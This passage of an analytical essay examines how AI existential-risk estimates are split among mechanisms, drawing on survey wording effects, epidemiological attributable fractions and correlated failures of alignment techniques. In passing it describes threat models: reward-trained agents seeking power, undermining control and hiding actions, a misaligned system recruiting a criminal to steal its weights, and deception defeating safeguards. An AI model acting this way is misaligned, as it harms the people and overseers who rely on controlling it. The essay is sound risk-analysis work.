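Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, multiply the chances that four barriers fail. Each barrier corresponds to a story about how humanity survives, and each story has its own weakness:

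| Survival story | What saves humanity | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Scientific obstacles keep AI from becoming powerful enough | AI could improve itself, or millions of human-level systems could be dangerous without being superintelligent |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Countries and companies benefit from continuing, and nobody can stop the race alone |
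| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | People and AI could compete for resources, and AI might resist human plans to control it |
| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful systems require ever more reliable safeguards |

The philosophers compare the barriers to slices of Swiss cheese. A disaster gets through only if the holes line up, so the calculation is:

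P(doom) = P(no technical plateau) × P(no ban, given no technical plateau) × P(alignment fails, given both) × P(oversight fails, given all three)

Suppose each of the four barriers has a 50% chance of working after the earlier ones have failed. The chance of doom is then 0.5⁴, or about 6%. Each barrier would need about a 68% chance of working to lower that to 1%. Cappelen and colleagues therefore think that an optimist needs a lot of confidence in the survival stories to rule out a significant risk.

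Soares's objection applies here too, because the calculation multiplies the probabilities of the failures needed for a disaster. A reader who gives each barrier a 50% chance of working may be too optimistic if one problem weakens several barriers. For example, intense competition could prevent a ban and also leave companies little time for alignment and oversight. If the first barrier has a 50% chance of working, but each of the three later ones has only a 30% chance once the earlier ones have failed, the risk rises to 0.5 × 0.7³, or 17%.

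The method also divides credit for survival rather than blame for catastrophe. Cappelen and colleagues compare humanity to a castaway whom two boat companies might rescue. If both send a boat, the castaway will take only one, though either would do. The odds of rescue depend on the chance that the first boat comes and the chance that the second comes when the first doesn't, regardless of which company gets the credit. Likewise, if AI research would have stalled anyway and governments also ban it, the total risk is the same whether one credits the technical obstacles or the ban.

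Survival stories help people choose precautions, but they don't show how much of the risk comes from each mechanism. Cappelen and colleagues deliberately don't compare disasters caused by weapons, viruses or gradual economic disempowerment. Their technical plateau has to stop both terrorists who misuse AI and misaligned systems that act alone, so the chance that it fails combines both risks.

Their total isn't directly comparable with Christiano's or Carlsmith's either. It covers a few thousand years and counts extinction, a drastic fall in population, or the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It doesn't count outcomes in which AI systems rule over people who keep much of their personal freedom, which Christiano would count as a takeover if the systems didn't share human values.

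### The estimates of September 2026

Personal estimates reached a much wider audience in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, supported him and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

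Coxon described future systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", according to PinkNews' *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans* (2026). Either a malicious user or a misaligned system could exploit these abilities. Hubinger considered current models a low risk and worried about systems that improve themselves beyond human control, according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*. GDN Online noted that he did not explain how such systems would kill everyone. DeepMind's safety team had classed his earlier threat model as goal misgeneralization that leads to power-seeking, but he did not say how much of the 10% came from that mechanism.

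News reports set these statements beside older figures from other well-known people. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, had estimated a 10% to 20% chance of extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%, which could include outcomes much milder than extinction. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* divided the danger into people weaponizing AI and people losing control of it, but none of these figures was broken down that way. Hinton described estimates of this kind as wild guesses.

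In his *personal statement on joining the openai board* (2026), Christiano estimated a 4% risk over the next year and 15% over the next three years, in a discussion of catastrophic and irreversible loss of control. He named two causes that would work together. The first is that once AI fully automates AI research, capabilities could advance more in six months than they had in nearly a decade. The second is that developers train AI agents to maximize reward, which could lead the agents to seek power, undermine human control and hide what they are doing. He thought recent incidents showed that this was not just a theoretical possibility.

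This is close to the DeepMind team's consensus model, but with much faster progress. Christiano gave no separate probabilities for the acceleration and the misalignment, so a reader can't tell how much his estimate would fall if one of them proved less likely. His figures imply that he expects the danger to grow. If control lasts through the first year, the remaining risk over the next two years is 11/96, or about 11%, which averages nearly 6% a year, compared with 4% in the first.

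The new 15% matches his 2023 figure for a takeover by systems that humans build, but it only covers the period up to September 2029, while the older figure had no calendar deadline. If he means roughly the same outcome by loss of control and takeover, his total must now be at least 15%, and is probably higher, because the risk would continue after that date.

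## Does the way of asking change the shares?

Soares and Carlsmith disagreed about whether breaking a disaster into steps makes it look too unlikely. Breaking it into alternative causes can also distort the answer. Psychologists have found that people give a cause more probability when a list splits it into several entries, and that they underestimate whatever the list leaves out. Their experiments dealt with subjects like car trouble and share prices, not AI. Researchers who survey AI experts have varied their questions much less, but enough to show that wording affects those answers too.

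### The missing branches of a fault tree

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, tested how people respond to an incomplete list of causes. They showed experienced mechanics a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with seven main branches: the battery, the starting system, the ignition system, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism, and "all other problems". The mechanics imagined 100 cars that would not start and divided them among the branches. Another group of mechanics did the same with a diagram that lacked three branches.

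The cars that belonged under the missing branches should all have moved to "all other problems". That category gained only about half of them, so people assigned the rest to causes still on the diagram. People who were not mechanics were even less sensitive to the omissions. Fischhoff and colleagues also found that splitting a branch in two increased the total that people assigned to it. The results show that different lists produce inconsistent answers, but not which list comes closest to the real causes of breakdowns.

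Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, found two reasons for this. People fail to think of causes the diagram doesn't mention, and they are unsure which category some causes belong in. Both problems could affect a list of AI mechanisms. A respondent might forget about Critch's web of automated firms if it isn't on the list, or remember it and put it in a category meant for something else.

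Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, proposed a more general explanation, that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events themselves. "Death from heart disease, cancer or another natural cause" seems more likely than "death from a natural cause", although both describe the same event. Describing the alternatives in more detail makes the original event seem less likely. When people judge an event and its opposite, the two probabilities add up to about 100%, but when they judge several alternatives separately, the total tends to be higher.

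People might take the extra detail as a hint from the researcher. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. A telephone number gives no hint about family size, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%. However, Idson, Krantz and colleagues found in *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment* that separate judgments sometimes add up to less than 100%, so the error doesn't always go in the same direction.

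### The pull towards equal shares

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, explained the fault-tree results differently. They suggested that people start by giving every option an equal share, called an ignorance prior, and then adjust too little for what they know. On the mechanics' full diagram, each of the seven branches would start at 14%. With three branches missing, "all other problems" would start at 25%, even though it would now cover four of the original seven branches, which together would have started at 57%.

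One of their experiments separates this explanation from support theory. They asked people how likely it was that a school other than Wharton would be the next to top a magazine's ranking of business schools. The probability did not rise when the question listed the alternatives as "Chicago or Harvard or Kellogg or Stanford or another school", but it did rise when each school had its own branch and its own estimate. The number of separate answers therefore mattered more than the amount of detail, at least for schools that everyone could easily think of.

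Fox, Bardolet and Lieb (2005) give figures for two more of these experiments in *Partition Dependence in Decision Analysis, Resource Allocation, and Consumer Choice*. In one, business students estimated where two stock indexes would close at the end of the year. For one index, "4,000 or below" was one of four options, and for the other it was split across three of the four. In the other experiment, members of a professional society for decision analysts estimated how many members it would have in five years. For half of them, "more than 1,000" was one of five options, and for the rest it was split across four of the five.

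| Event | Median as a single option | Median total when split | Equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jakarta index at 4,000 or below | 25% | 75% | 25% and 75% |
| NASDAQ index at 4,000 or below | 25% | 50% | 25% and 75% |
| Society has more than 1,000 members | 12% | 27% | 20% and 80% |

The students knew almost nothing about the Jakarta index, and their median answers matched the equal shares exactly. They knew more about the NASDAQ, and their answers moved only partly away from equal shares. The decision analysts draw up such lists for a living, but they still gave the same event more than twice the probability when the list split it into more options.

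A simple formula gives a rough measure of the pull:

answer = w × equal share + (1 − w) × belief

Here *w* is the weight on the equal share, from 0 for someone who ignores it to 1 for someone who relies on nothing else. If two groups have the same beliefs, *w* is the difference between their answers divided by the difference between their equal shares. This gives 50/50, or 1, for the Jakarta index, 25/50, or 0.5, for the NASDAQ, and 15/60, or 0.25, for the decision analysts. These figures are approximate because they come from medians.

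The effect also holds up reasonably well in newer research. In a 2003 study, students gave a median of 30% when asked whether Sunday would be hotter than every other day of the next week, but 15% when asked whether the hottest day would be Sunday. The first wording suggests two possibilities, while the second suggests seven, one for each day. Ding and Feldman, in *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, repeated four experiments from that study with 603 Americans. Most of the effects on probability judgments reappeared but were weaker. One judgment question and an experiment on real choices did not consistently support the effect.

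The job applicant experiment is the closest to AI forecasting because participants had some evidence but not enough to settle the question. They read part of a recommendation letter and estimated the applicant's chance of success. In the original study, the median estimate was 40% when the wording suggested two outcomes and 23% when it suggested a separate outcome for each candidate. Ding and Feldman found a smaller effect in the same direction.

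### Were the 2020 answers pulled towards equal shares?

Clarke and colleagues' 2020 survey had six options, counting "other", so an equal share was 16.7%. The mean for each of the five named scenarios was between 15% and 18%, as one would expect if safety researchers started from equal shares and adjusted too little. Their low confidence in their answers makes this more plausible, because people stay closest to equal shares when they know least.

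Arithmetic explains part of the match. "Other" had a mean of 25%, which left about 75% for the five named scenarios, or 15% each on average. Arithmetic doesn't explain why the five means were so close to one another, but this could have happened if researchers favoured different scenarios and their differences averaged out.

The wide spread of individual answers also counts against a strong pull toward equal shares. A quarter of the answers for the "Superintelligence" scenario were 5% or lower. If *w* had been 0.5, nobody could have answered below 8.3%, even if they thought the scenario impossible. In this model, *w* was at most 0.3 for anyone who answered 5%, and at most 0.36 for anyone who gave a scenario 70%. Equal shares might still have strongly influenced respondents with less definite views. Since everyone saw the same list, there is no way to tell how much a different one would have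 changed their answers.

The fault-tree experiments suggest that the survey's share for "other" may be too small. Researchers gave "other" more than any named scenario, but the mechanics also gave "all other problems" more when branches were missing, and the increase was too small to cover the missing branches. If the survey had named some of the scenarios that respondents had in mind for "other", the shares for those scenarios might have come more from the original five than from "other".

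### How splitting misalignment could raise its total

Splitting an item into parts can substantially raise its total importance rating. In a study that Fox, Bardolet and Lieb describe, business students rated what mattered to them in a job. One group gave "job security" a weight of 0.30. Another group rated "stability of the firm" and "personal job security" separately, giving them 0.20 and 0.24, a total of 0.44.

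Something similar could happen to misalignment. Suppose a researcher believes that misalignment accounts for 50% of the risk, misuse for 30%, structural causes for 15% and everything else for 5%. Suppose also that *w* is 0.5, as it was for the students and the NASDAQ. The researcher's answers then depend on which category the list divides into three:

| List | Misalignment | Misuse | Structural | Other |
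|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four categories | 37.5% | 27.5% | 20% | 15% |
| Misalignment split into three | 50% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| Misuse split into three | 33% | 40% | 16% | 11% |

The list might split misalignment into specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and deceptive alignment, or split misuse into biological attacks, cyberattacks and propaganda. Either looks like a reasonable way to add detail, but whichever category is split gets the larger share. With the decision analysts' *w* of 0.25, misalignment would stay ahead even if misuse were split, but only by 42% to 35%.

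In this example, the list that splits misalignment happens to give the researcher's true figure of 50%, so keeping a category whole is not always safer than splitting it. A list distorts answers least when each category's share of the options roughly matches its probability, which the person writing the list doesn't know in advance.

This matters when adding up results based on the MIT taxonomy, which has more entries for misuse than for misalignment. When the Delphi experts chose their greatest concerns, three of the options were forms of misuse and only one named misalignment. Their separate ratings didn't have to total 100%, so the pull towards equal shares doesn't apply to them in the same way, but adding the ratings would still favour whichever mechanism had more entries.

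### A narrower question with a higher answer

The best test of wording among AI researchers comes from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in late 2023. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, collected answers from 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. They used three versions of a question about human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and each respondent saw only one:

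| What causes the extinction or disempowerment | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

Extinction from losing control of AI is one kind of extinction from AI advances, so it can't be the more likely of the two. Yet its median was twice as high. Different people answered each version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the groups were large and random, and the difference between the means is about 2.7 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be chance. The 2022 survey also had medians of 5% and 10% for these two questions, with much smaller groups.

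The doubling of the median overstates the change. Many people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only a fifth. The proportion of respondents who gave 10% or more ranged from 41% to 51% across the three versions.

One possible explanation, from support theory, is that naming loss of control gives respondents a definite story to imagine. Another is that some respondents misread the question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans were unable to control advanced AI, which would justify a higher answer. Dividing one answer by the other doesn't give a valid share of the risk from loss of control, because the result would be 200% using the medians and 120% using the means.

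Grace and colleagues found a similar inconsistency with a fourth question. They asked respondents to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divide 100% among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. "Extremely bad", with human extinction as the example, received a mean of 9%. This category includes more than extinction, and respondents were told to assume very capable AI, so the figure should have been at least as high as those from the extinction questions. It was much lower, perhaps because respondents had to weigh extremely bad outcomes against better ones.

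A related 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues cite, found a much larger effect. College graduates who saw the odds of other rare events as examples gave estimates of existential risk from AI that were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of graduates who didn't. A fall of six orders of magnitude would take 5% down to 1 in 20 million. Grace and colleagues expect AI researchers to be less sensitive to such examples because they have more expertise and more practice with numbers. Respondents who had thought more about AI risk also tended to give higher figures.

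### Objections to the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 researchers invited to take the survey, but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, for its article *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to being asked to assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything, which some AI researchers doubt. He also thought that few respondents had analyzed the risks carefully, and wanted funding for research that would.

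Katja Grace, who led the survey, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should find out. She didn't think asking this had to exclude other questions. Her reply is a good defence of asking the question, but it doesn't answer Dietterich's doubts about how much the numbers are worth.

Dietterich's complaint about assuming advanced AI applies to the question about long-run outcomes, but not to the three about extinction, which don't ask respondents to assume it. The question with the assumption also had the lowest mean of the four. He may still be right that a questionnaire full of dangers makes danger seem more likely, but the survey can't test that because it had no comparison group with a more neutral questionnaire.

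Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who regretted taking part, complained that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. The version about losing control comes closest to naming a mechanism and had the highest answers, which suggests that specifying one would not necessarily lower them.

### What an open question measures

A survey from University College London seems to show that AI researchers worry very little about extinction. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, describes how the team asked more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries "What worries you most about AI?" Respondents answered in their own words, and the team sorted 3,718 answers into about fifty categories by hand. These are some of the results:

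| Concern | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Power concentration | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

The 3.4% measures how readily existential risk comes to mind as a researcher's main worry, not the probability of extinction or the proportion of researchers who consider extinction a serious possibility. Someone who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity might still write about jobs, because unemployment seems more certain or has already affected people they know. Half of the respondents to the AI Impacts survey could therefore give extinction a probability of at least 5% while very few researchers in the London survey named it as their greatest worry. Karanam states that the answers were valuable for reasons other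 than their predictive power.

People also report much more concern about other dangers when prompted. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much concern each of 11 listed scenarios deserved, and 73% chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. Only about a tenth of the London answers mentioned malicious use. The respondents and the questions differed, but ticking several boxes on a list is far easier than thinking of several dangers and writing them down.

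An open question avoids pulling people towards equal shares on a fixed list, but the researchers then have to sort the answers, and their categories affect the result. Counted together, "alignment and control", "existential risk" and "disempowerment" account for up to 8.4% of the answers, more than twice the figure for existential risk alone. The team also separated deliberate harm from incorrect or inappropriate use, but its example of inappropriate use is an answer about a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which could easily describe a criminal. Karanam acknowledges that few respondents explained what kind of misuse they meant.

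### Deadline, threshold, policy and respondents

A survey's deadline can change the shares if some mechanisms need more advanced AI than others. Adding "within the next 100 years" made little difference to the total in the AI Impacts survey, but a deadline of five or twenty years could exclude many scenarios with misaligned systems. Estimates of when advanced AI will arrive also depend on how the question is asked. When Grace and colleagues gave respondents fixed years and asked for probabilities, the answers implied a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 34 years. When they gave fixed probabilities and asked for years, the figure was 17 years. A researcher dividing the risk over the next twenty years could give misalignment a very different share depending on which estimate they assumed.

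Changing how severe a disaster must be to count can reverse the shares. Suppose misuse causes 90% of the AI disasters that kill at least a million people, and misalignment causes the other 10%. If 1% of the misuse disasters and 50% of the misalignment disasters become existential catastrophes, then 0.9% of all the disasters are existential catastrophes caused by misuse (0.90 × 0.01) and 5% are ones caused by misalignment (0.10 × 0.50). Misalignment therefore causes 10% of the disasters but about 85% of the existential catastrophes.

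Assumptions about policy affect the shares when precautions work better against some mechanisms than others. The Delphi experts expected mitigation to reduce the danger from competition more than the danger from misuse or misalignment. If a survey doesn't specify future precautions, respondents can assume different ones, so some of their disagreement about mechanisms may be about what governments and companies will do.

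The choice of respondents can have an even larger effect on the total. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an audience at Harvard University that answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. Before the event, the audience's mean answer was 50.5% and its median was in the 40% to 60% range, compared with a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5% among the AI researchers. People who choose to attend an event about AI risk are probably more worried than most, but the gap doesn't measure self-selection alone. The question was also worded slightly differently and offered ranges instead of a blank space, and AI had advanced in the more than two years between the surveys.

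Self-selection may affect expert surveys too. Only 15% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part, which is normal for a survey of that size. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation and told Scientific American that such surveys probably attract junior people with less email to answer, or people eager to make their views known. She also noted that the survey left out the main conferences on AI ethics. People who attend those conferences might have attributed more of the risk to misuse or the concentration of power, but the survey didn't divide the risk in a way that could show this.

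### Better ways to ask

The most useful improvement would be to give random groups of respondents different lists. One group could divide the risk among six options, three of them forms of misalignment, while another group had three forms of misuse instead. If misalignment received 50% from the first group and 33% from the other, the list would clearly matter, and the difference would show how much. The equal shares for misalignment are 50% and 17%, so *w* would be about 0.5. Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of what respondents believe:

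belief = (answer − w × equal share) / (1 − w)

For the group with three misalignment options, this is (50 − 0.5 × 50) / 0.5, or 50%. Averaging the two groups' answers would give about 42%, because both are pulled somewhat towards equal shares. The correction assumes that the pull is equally strong for every option and every respondent, which is unlikely to be exactly true. In *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*, Clemen and Ulu use a similar model to reduce the bias. They designed their method for quantities such as prices, so researchers would have to test whether it works for lists of mechanisms.

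Respondents could also divide the same risk twice, first between misalignment, misuse and other causes, and then afresh between the separate mechanisms. If someone gives misalignment 40% as a whole but their figures for its parts add up to 55%, the interviewer can show them both totals and ask which they think is right. The business-school experiment suggests that listing a broad category's parts in its description does not necessarily raise the probability people give it. That might not hold for AI mechanisms, because many respondents would not have thought of them without the description.

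The question should also state its conditions. For example, respondents could suppose that, before 2050, AI has caused the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, and that governments kept today's safety rules until then. The question would also have to specify where mixed cases belong, such as a misaligned system that recruits a human accomplice. Respondents should give both their total risk and their shares, so that others can calculate the probability of each mechanism. A short written explanation would partly address Dietterich's complaint that nobody has to back up a prediction, and would show whether two people with the same figure had the same scenario in mind.

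## What happens when several mechanisms cause the same catastrophe?

Suppose a misaligned AI system persuades a criminal to steal its weights, and together they cause a disaster that neither could have caused alone. Either preventing the misalignment or stopping the criminal would have prevented the disaster. By that test, each cause accounts for the whole disaster, and their shares add up to 200%. A questionnaire can include a rule for classifying such cases, but preventing either cause would still have prevented the disaster. Epidemiologists have the same problem when several causes contribute to one case of a disease, and have developed ways to deal with it.

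### Why the shares can exceed 100%

Epidemiologists often measure a cause's importance by its attributable fraction, the proportion of cases that would not have occurred without it:

attributable fraction = (risk now − risk without the cause) / risk now

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, illustrate this with invented rates of head and neck cancer, in cases per 100,000 people per year:

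| | Does not drink | Drinks |
|---|---|---|
| Does not smoke | 1 | 3 |
| Smokes | 4 | 12 |

Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate would have been 3 instead of 12 if they had never smoked, so smoking accounts for 9/12 of their cases, or 75%. If they had never drunk, the rate would have been 4, so alcohol accounts for 8/12, or 67%. The two fractions add up to 142% because some of the cancers required both. Some epidemiologists dispute whether such totals make sense, according to Columbia Public Health's *Adjusted Attributable Fractions*, but the arithmetic follows from the definition.

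Rothman's model of sufficient and component causes explains the double counting. A sufficient cause is a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces the disease, and each condition in the set is a component cause. A light comes on only if it has power, good wiring, a working bulb and a switch in the right position, though people call the switch the cause because it is usually the last of these to change. Most diseases have several sufficient causes, and one component can belong to more than one of them.

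Each case counts once for every cause it required, so the fractions attributed to different causes can add up to any total, with no upper limit. Rothman and Greenland describe a dispute from the 1970s, when scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that workplace exposures caused as much as 40% of cancer. Critics added up the percentages for other causes, such as smoking, diet and alcohol, and argued that much less than 40% remained. Their argument fails because one cancer can result from both smoking and asbestos. An AI researcher would make the same mistake by arguing that misuse causes at most 20% of the risk because perfect alignment would prevent 80% of it.

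A broad enough category can have an attributable fraction of 100% by definition. The 2020 survey of safety researchers counted only catastrophes that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently, so the fraction for bad decisions about AI was 100% however respondents answered. Specification gaming could also have a large fraction.

### The same risk with two different answers

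Suppose the total risk of an AI catastrophe is 20 percentage points. Misalignment alone accounts for 8 points, misuse alone for 4, and the remaining 8 come from catastrophes that involve both. The effect of removing one cause depends on whether those shared catastrophes require both. Both are necessary in the example of the criminal and the stolen weights, but either is enough when a terrorist group and a misaligned system are each about to release a deadly pathogen.

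| | Both necessary in the shared cases | Either enough in the shared cases |
|---|---|---|
| Removing misalignment prevents | 16 points (80%) | 8 points (40%) |
| Removing misuse prevents | 12 points (60%) | 4 points (20%) |
| Sum of the two | 140% | 60% |
| Removing both prevents | 20 points (100%) | 20 points (100%) |

In the AI example, 40% of the risk seems to be missing when either cause is enough, because removing one cause doesn't prevent the catastrophe while the other remains. The causes of that 40% are fully known, but a reader might attribute it to causes that nobody has identified. *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* describes a similar inference in breast cancer research, where people took an attributable fraction of about 25% for the major known risk factors to mean that 75% of the disease was not understood.

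All these figures assume that someone could remove one cause and leave everything else unchanged. Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell warn in *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (2020) that "removing" a risk factor can be ambiguous. For example, a population could reach the same healthy diet score through many different diets, with different effects on strokes. Misalignment could likewise disappear because researchers learned to align AI or because nobody built advanced systems, and the second would also eliminate much of the misuse. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that better alignment could even increase misuse. If so, removing misalignment would prevent less than the table suggests.

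### What a fair division leaves out

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1951, is a way to divide a joint result among the contributors so that their shares add up to the whole. To apply it to risk, one removes the causes one at a time, records how much risk each removal prevents, and averages the results over every possible order. Two causes have only two orders:

| Order of removal | Both necessary: misalignment | Both necessary: misuse | Either enough: misalignment | Either enough: misuse |
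|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment first | 16 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| Misuse first | 8 | 12 | 16 | 4 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

The method splits the 8 shared points equally, so misalignment gets 12 points and misuse gets 8 in both situations. These shares add up to 20, but they don't show whether solving misalignment alone would remove 16 points or only 8. People need to know that to decide what to work on, though they may not need it to assign blame. The review *Unraveling Causality* separates these two aims in epidemiology, where the model of sufficient causes addresses why something happens, and comparisons with a world without the cause address "what if?"

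The equal split is also only a convention. Rothman and Greenland give the example of chickens whose legs turn yellow only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn to several breeds sees yellow legs in just one of them and attributes the trait to genes. Another farmer, who keeps only that breed and varies the feed, attributes it to diet. Rothman and Greenland conclude that there is no reasonable way to divide the causation between genes and diet. The Shapley value would assign half to each, which is fair but adds no information about what causes the trait.

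The number of possible orders grows quickly with the number of causes. Ferguson and colleagues used the same kind of averaging for ten risk factors for stroke and called the result the "average attributable fraction". Ten factors can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so they sampled 10,000. The averages ranged from 1.4% for alcohol to 23% for high blood pressure. They added up to 88.6%, the estimated proportion of strokes that would not occur if all ten factors were absent.

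### When one mechanism leads to another

In many accounts of AI catastrophe, the mechanisms form a chain. For example, a race between companies leads to weak testing, which lets a deceptive system through. Suppose the chance of weak testing is 80% with a race and 30% without one, and a deceptive system has a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe if testing is weak and a 5% chance if it is good. The risk of catastrophe is then 21% with a race (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.05) and 11% without one (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.05).

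| Change | Remaining risk | Share of the risk prevented |
|---|---|---|
| No race | 11% | 48% |
| Good testing, whether or not there is a race | 5% | 76% |
| No deceptive systems | 0% | 100% |

The shares add up to 224%, and they also depend on the order in which the mechanisms are removed. Ending the race prevents 10 points if nobody has improved the testing, but nothing if testing is already good, because the race adds risk only through its effect on testing. Ferguson and colleagues call these order-dependent figures sequential attributable fractions. For any single order, they add up to the correct total. Ending the race, then fixing the testing, then eliminating deception prevents 10, 6 and 5 points, a total of 21. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) proposes dividing the total this way, using one chosen sequence.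 That works well if everyone agrees on the sequence, but a different one would give the race a different share.

Estimates that ignore how one cause leads to another tend to understate the early causes. For example, physical inactivity raises the risk of stroke partly by raising blood pressure. When Ferguson and colleagues included such indirect effects, the average fraction of strokes attributed to inactivity rose from 16.5% to 19.5%, and the fraction attributed to high blood pressure fell from 23.8% to 23.0%. Estimates of AI risk probably understate structural causes in the same way, since competition mostly does harm by making other failures more likely.

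A chain can also begin outside AI. The forum entry *compound existential risk* gives an example in which climate change increases international tensions, which then trigger an AI race. If the race ended in catastrophe, a forecaster could reasonably count the catastrophe under climate change, structural risk or whatever finally went wrong with the AI.

### When one catastrophe comes first

A catastrophe can also prevent a later one, which philosophers and epidemiologists call pre-emption. Suppose misuse has a 20% chance of destroying civilization in the next ten years, and misalignment has a 30% chance of doing so in the ten years after that if civilization survives the first ten. The risk from misalignment is then 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%, and the total is 44%.

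Misuse causes 20 of those 44 points, but preventing it would lower the total by only 14 points, to 30%, because misalignment would still cause a catastrophe later in the other 6. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, distinguish etiologic cases, in which the disease would not have occurred when it did without the cause, from excess cases, in which it would not have occurred at all by the end of the study. Misuse therefore accounts for 20 points of etiologic risk and 14 points of excess risk.

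The result depends heavily on when the study period ends. If it ends after ten years, preventing misuse would avert all 20 points, because misalignment would not yet have caused a catastrophe. Over twenty years, preventing misuse in those 6 points only delays the catastrophe. The delay could still be valuable because it would give researchers more time to solve alignment, but the calculation doesn't include that benefit.

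Pre-emption also means that adding separate risks overstates the total. The 20% and 30% in this example sum to 50%, but the combined risk is 44% if they are independent. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, point out that humanity has to survive every such risk, so for independent risks the chances of survival multiply. Here the chance of survival is 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, which leaves a 44% risk. Elga agreed in an online discussion that the multiplication makes very little difference when all the risks are close to zero. Two independent risks of 2% and 3% overlap by only 0.06 percentage points, so adding them works for someone with low estimates, but not for someone who thinks several mechanisms are each quite likely to end civilization.

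### Causes that several mechanisms share

Mechanisms overlap more when they depend on the same conditions. Gatto and Campbell imagine a disease that can develop in two ways. If the two ways together require three separate conditions, each present in 40% of people, both are complete in 6.4% of people (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). If the two ways share a condition, so that only two are needed in total, the figure rises to 16% (0.4 × 0.4).

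For AI, the shared condition might be carelessness. A company that skimps on security and testing makes it easier both for thieves to steal a model and for a misaligned model to escape notice. Suppose the world is equally likely to be careless or careful, and that misalignment and misuse each have a 38% chance of causing a catastrophe in a careless world and a 2% chance in a careful one. Each then has a 20% chance overall. If the two were independent, both would cause a catastrophe in 4% of cases, and at least one would in 36%. Because carelessness makes both more likely, the figures are instead about 7% and 33%.

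Sharing a cause slightly lowers the total risk, because the disasters happen together more often. Reducing carelessness, the shared cause, is also the best way to lower the risk. Making the world careful would cut the total from 33% to 4%, so almost 90% of the risk is attributable to carelessness. A survey that listed only misalignment and misuse would leave it out.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

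Many developers rely on defence in depth, which means using several safeguards so that one can catch what another misses, but safeguards can share weaknesses. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) show how much defence in depth depends on safeguards failing independently. Ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion times if their failures were independent. If they always failed in the same conditions, they would all fail together 10% of the time, which is worse than a single technique that fails 1% of the time.

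Even partial overlap in what causes the techniques to fail removes most of the benefit of combining them. Suppose there is a 5% chance of some condition that defeats all ten techniques, such as unusually skilful deception, and that their other failures are independent. Each technique could still fail 10% of the time, but all ten would fail together about 5% of the time. Nearly all of that risk would come from the shared condition, so adding an eleventh technique with the same weakness would hardly help.

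Dung and Mai compared seven techniques:

- Human feedback: training on people's ratings of a model's outputs.
- AI feedback: another model rates the outputs using written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training: a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model.
- Debate: two systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Representation engineering: researchers find and alter patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
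- Scientist AI: a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals in the world.
- Iterated amplification: people break hard tasks into parts for AI systems, then use the combined results to train better systems.

They then considered seven conditions that could make a technique fail, and judged from the literature and each technique's design whether it was vulnerable. These are the ratings in their summary table:

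| Condition | Vulnerable techniques | Unclear |
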